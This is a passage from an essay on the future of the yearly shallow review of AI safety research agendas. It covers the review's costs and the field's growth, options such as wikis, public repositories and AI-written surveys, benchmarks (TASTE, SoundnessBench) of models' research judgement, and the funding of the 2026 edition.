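Starting with a mentor doesn't remove the need to choose, either. SPAR's *Research Projects* page for spring 2026 lists 137 projects, almost twice the number of agendas in the 2025 review. Some are outside the review's scope, such as one led by Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio on applying lessons from other kinds of regulation to the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders. The BlueDot facilitator puts SPAR's acceptance rate at about 20% for people who apply to three to five projects. Mara would have to pick a handful from 137 short descriptions, and she would have a good chance of being rejected from all of them.

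Her reading would help her recognise a project on unlearning even if its title used other words, and ask the mentor how they planned to deal with the objection that existing tests are inconclusive. She should also be willing to change her mind. If a good mentor offered her a place on a project about weak-to-strong generalization, she should probably take it, because her reasons for preferring unlearning were modest and she would learn much more from working with someone who knew the subject.

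## Can continuous updating or AI replace the yearly review?

Arb Research expect that the field will eventually be too big for people to list by hand in this much detail, even with help from language models. They estimate that it grows by about 20% a year. The 70 or so entries in the 2025 edition took roughly 140 hours to write, so at that growth rate an equally detailed edition in 2029 would take about 290 hours.

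That is about seven weeks of full-time work for one person. It would cost $29,000 at the $100 an hour Leech quoted in 2024, not counting the time spent collecting links. The list would need more funding, but growth of 20% a year wouldn't make it impractical for quite a while.

Most of the fourfold rise in links between 2023 and 2025 came from a more thorough search or looser criteria, which can't keep adding links at that pace, so the rise is less alarming than it looks. The 2029 edition would have about 1,660 links if they grew only as fast as the field, compared with 12,800 if they kept quadrupling every two years.

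The 20% could be too low, though. According to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, about 100 full-time researchers were working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. That is growth of 29% a year, which would double the field in 2.7 years. The 2025 figure may well come from McAleese, who counted 604. The article also points out that AI can already do some of the coding in alignment research. If this lets each researcher publish more, the number of papers reviewers have to keep up with will grow faster than the number of researchers.

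A yearly list also goes out of date between editions. With 20% annual growth, at least one in six people in the field when a new edition appears will have joined since the last one. The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem. Its team published the first report in January 2025 and an interim update that October, arguing that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). They kept the yearly report and added updates, which is less drastic than replacing it.

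### Who would do the updating?

A community wiki would let anyone correct an entry at once. In 2024, for example, Steve Byrnes could have restored his own missing entry without asking. But the readers who reported mistakes in the reviews had mostly checked the entries on their own research, and a wiki's editors would probably do the same. The entries on academics who never visit the site would still get little attention. Somebody would also have to settle disputes, such as whether a post criticises an agenda or only explains it.

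Alternatively, the researchers behind each agenda could own the document that describes it. They would get the basic facts right more often than an outsider who spends two hours on it. For example, the 2025 edition included made-up titles for AE Studio's papers, a mistake AE Studio would be very unlikely to make. But owners have less reason to look for critiques of their work, and people who have abandoned an agenda may not update its document to say so. Some agendas also have no obvious owner. Nobody leads iterative alignment, so an editor would still have to write that entry and remind the owners of the other 70 or so agendas to update theirs.

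If corrections went through a public repository, outsiders could propose exact changes, such as a new link, and a few maintainers would decide which to accept. Arb Research already publish their data and code in a public repository, and they invite readers of the post to report errors in the comments. Most readers probably find it easier to leave a comment than to edit a data file. The repository would keep a better record of who changed what, but the maintainers would still have to check each change.

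The team has also considered making the review "real-time rather than annual", as they told a reader who offered to help with future versions, but they haven't described how this would work. They already gather links throughout the year, so publishing those links as they find them would take little extra effort. Sorting them, rewriting the entries and looking for critiques would take about as many hours as before, spread over twelve months.

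The outside checking would be harder to spread over the year. The team asked 60 people to look at the 2025 draft, and few of them would want such a request every month. A new edition also attracts readers who notice some of the mistakes, while a small change to a web page may attract nobody. So a continuous version could easily be more current but less accurate. The team could address this by labelling new links with something like "not yet checked" and sending the whole list to specialists once a year.

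### Longterm Wiki

Ozzie Gooen, whose organisation QURI built the website for the 2025 edition, tried a much more automated approach. His Longterm Wiki covers AI safety, organisations in the field and related subjects. Language models wrote all of it, mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run software. Gooen gave the wiki roughly the point of view of a typical person who cares about the long-term future and expects AI to greatly affect it. He also had the models rate each page for importance and supply many numerical estimates.

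A basic page cost him about $3 to $6, and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30. At those prices, a page for each of the shallow review's 70 agendas would cost $210 to $2,100 in total. The time spent writing the human version comes to about $14,000 at Leech's rate.

This comparison leaves out the cost of checking. Paying a person $100 an hour to spend half an hour checking a basic page would cost 8 to 17 times as much as writing the page. The wiki's pages need checking because Gooen warned that any percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. The staffing estimates in the shallow reviews are also guesses, but the people who made them can explain what they counted.

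The wiki has not been actively maintained since May 2026, probably because Gooen was leaving QURI. In June he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he would start working on AI safety at Google DeepMind the following week. QURI had mainly been him for the past year, and his departure left it with no full-time employees. He had also felt limited by his computing budget. He did not mention the wiki, so this explanation is inferred from the timing.

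QURI has enough money to pay for servers, software upkeep and bookkeeping for at least four years. That will keep its main tools running, but a survey of a changing field also needs somebody to notice what has changed. Gooen's list of projects to keep or close doesn't include the shallow review's website, so the next team may have to maintain it themselves if they want to use it.

This kind of upkeep may be hard to fund. When a reader suggested taking over QURI with about $1 million over two years, Gooen replied that raising much smaller sums had not been easy. He thought most funders in his community now concentrated on specific areas such as technical AI safety or biological risks. A survey of AI safety should be easier to fund than software for making estimates, but a live version needs money for as long as people rely on it, whereas a funder can pay for one edition and then stop.

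Even a private wiki built by a language model needs maintenance. A journalist at the technology newsletter Platformer had a model build one and called it easily the most useful thing he had tried that year for the desk-bound parts of his job, but he also compared it to a vintage sports car because of the maintenance it required. He has a good reason to keep it up because he uses the wiki for his own reporting, whereas people who maintain a public survey mostly do it for others.

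### What can AI do?

AI already does much of the finding, extracting and initial sorting. In 2025 its main failures were omissions and invented titles. Invented titles should be easier to prevent, because a program could open every link, compare the title on the page with the title in the list, and send any mismatch to a person. It could also flag dead links and duplicates, and none of these checks requires judgement about research.

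Omissions are harder to detect because the missing papers aren't on the list to be checked. The reviewers could measure them by counting how many of the relevant papers on some specialists' reading lists the software had found. If it missed 30% of the papers on one subject and 5% on another, they would know where to search by hand.

Judging which research is worth doing is a different kind of task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do it for AI safety. The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that could have prompted each one, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals in response to the questions.

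Experienced safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs. The models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, did worse than the estimate for human researchers:

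| Who chose | Pairs | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with scores drawn from different people | All 92 | 77% |
| Researchers, with one person scoring both proposals | 50 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All 92 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74 pairs answering different questions | 69% |

The last two rows suggest that Fable 5 did much worse than guessing when both proposals answered the same question. If the 74 pairs are part of the 92, it got about 51 of those 74 right but only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in these cases models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, whereas an experienced researcher may prefer one that partly ignores the question but contains a better idea. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but a newcomer may get better help from the model in choosing between agendas, which answer different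 questions, than in choosing between two unlearning methods, which answer the same one.

The overall result is uncertain too. Each model's score has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. There are too few pairs to show that they have worse judgement than Fable 5, but there is no sign in these results that being good at other tasks makes a model good at this one.

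A reader objected in the comments on *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. By the reader's calculation, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. This is a good reason not to treat 60% as the model's limit. But the conditions are close to those of a shallow review, whose writers often have less than ten minutes for each paper.

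The labels also reflect researchers' preferences, and researchers often disagree. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. Discussion and the restriction to confident answers raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with large score differences raised it further. The 92 pairs are therefore the ones people most easily agreed on, and many real choices between agendas would have been excluded.

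A larger test avoids some of these problems. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and labelled them with the soundness scores that referees had given the papers. With that many proposals, the margin of error from chance alone is about 3 points instead of 10. But soundness is only part of what a newcomer needs to know, because a proposal can have a good method and still address a question that hardly matters for safety.

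Taste in research matters less for the shallow reviews than it might seem, because the reviewers mostly refuse to judge quality. A model with poor taste could still compile a decent list of who is working on lie detectors. Taste would matter much more for the opinionated survey that one reader of the 2023 edition proposed, or for deciding which of five critiques a beginner should read first.

### The 2026 edition

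The yearly review is continuing for now. Leech, who can recommend grants on Manifund, agreed there to fund the whole 2026 edition. He called the review important for bringing people into the field and making sense of it, and thought enough had happened in 2026 to justify another. His examples were the return of theory, "voluntary alignment", "legal alignment" and "meta-models". The 2025 edition has no entries with the last three names.

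Leech is taking none of the money, but he disclosed that he ran the past editions, so he has an interest in the series' reputation. He also said that "Stephen and the crew", presumably including Stephen McAleese, had done most of the work on those editions and were very reliable. His account is useful evidence because he has seen them work, but a funder with no connection to the series might have asked harder questions about whether it should continue in the same form.

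Leech wrote that anyone could now "vibecode" a version of the review, meaning have an AI model write the software for it with little human involvement. But he predicted that the team would still have to rethink many of the categories by hand, because the AI's taxonomy had been very poor in the previous year's experiments. Models have improved a great deal since then, and he thought it was worth checking again.

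The check would be fairly easy to run. The team could ask a current model to propose categories for the collected links, then have some newcomers look for particular agendas using those categories and others using the human-made ones. If both groups did equally well, the reviewers could stop doing the most laborious part of the sorting by hand.

The 2026 edition had not appeared by 5 December 2026. It isn't late, since the previous two came out on 29 December and 17 December.
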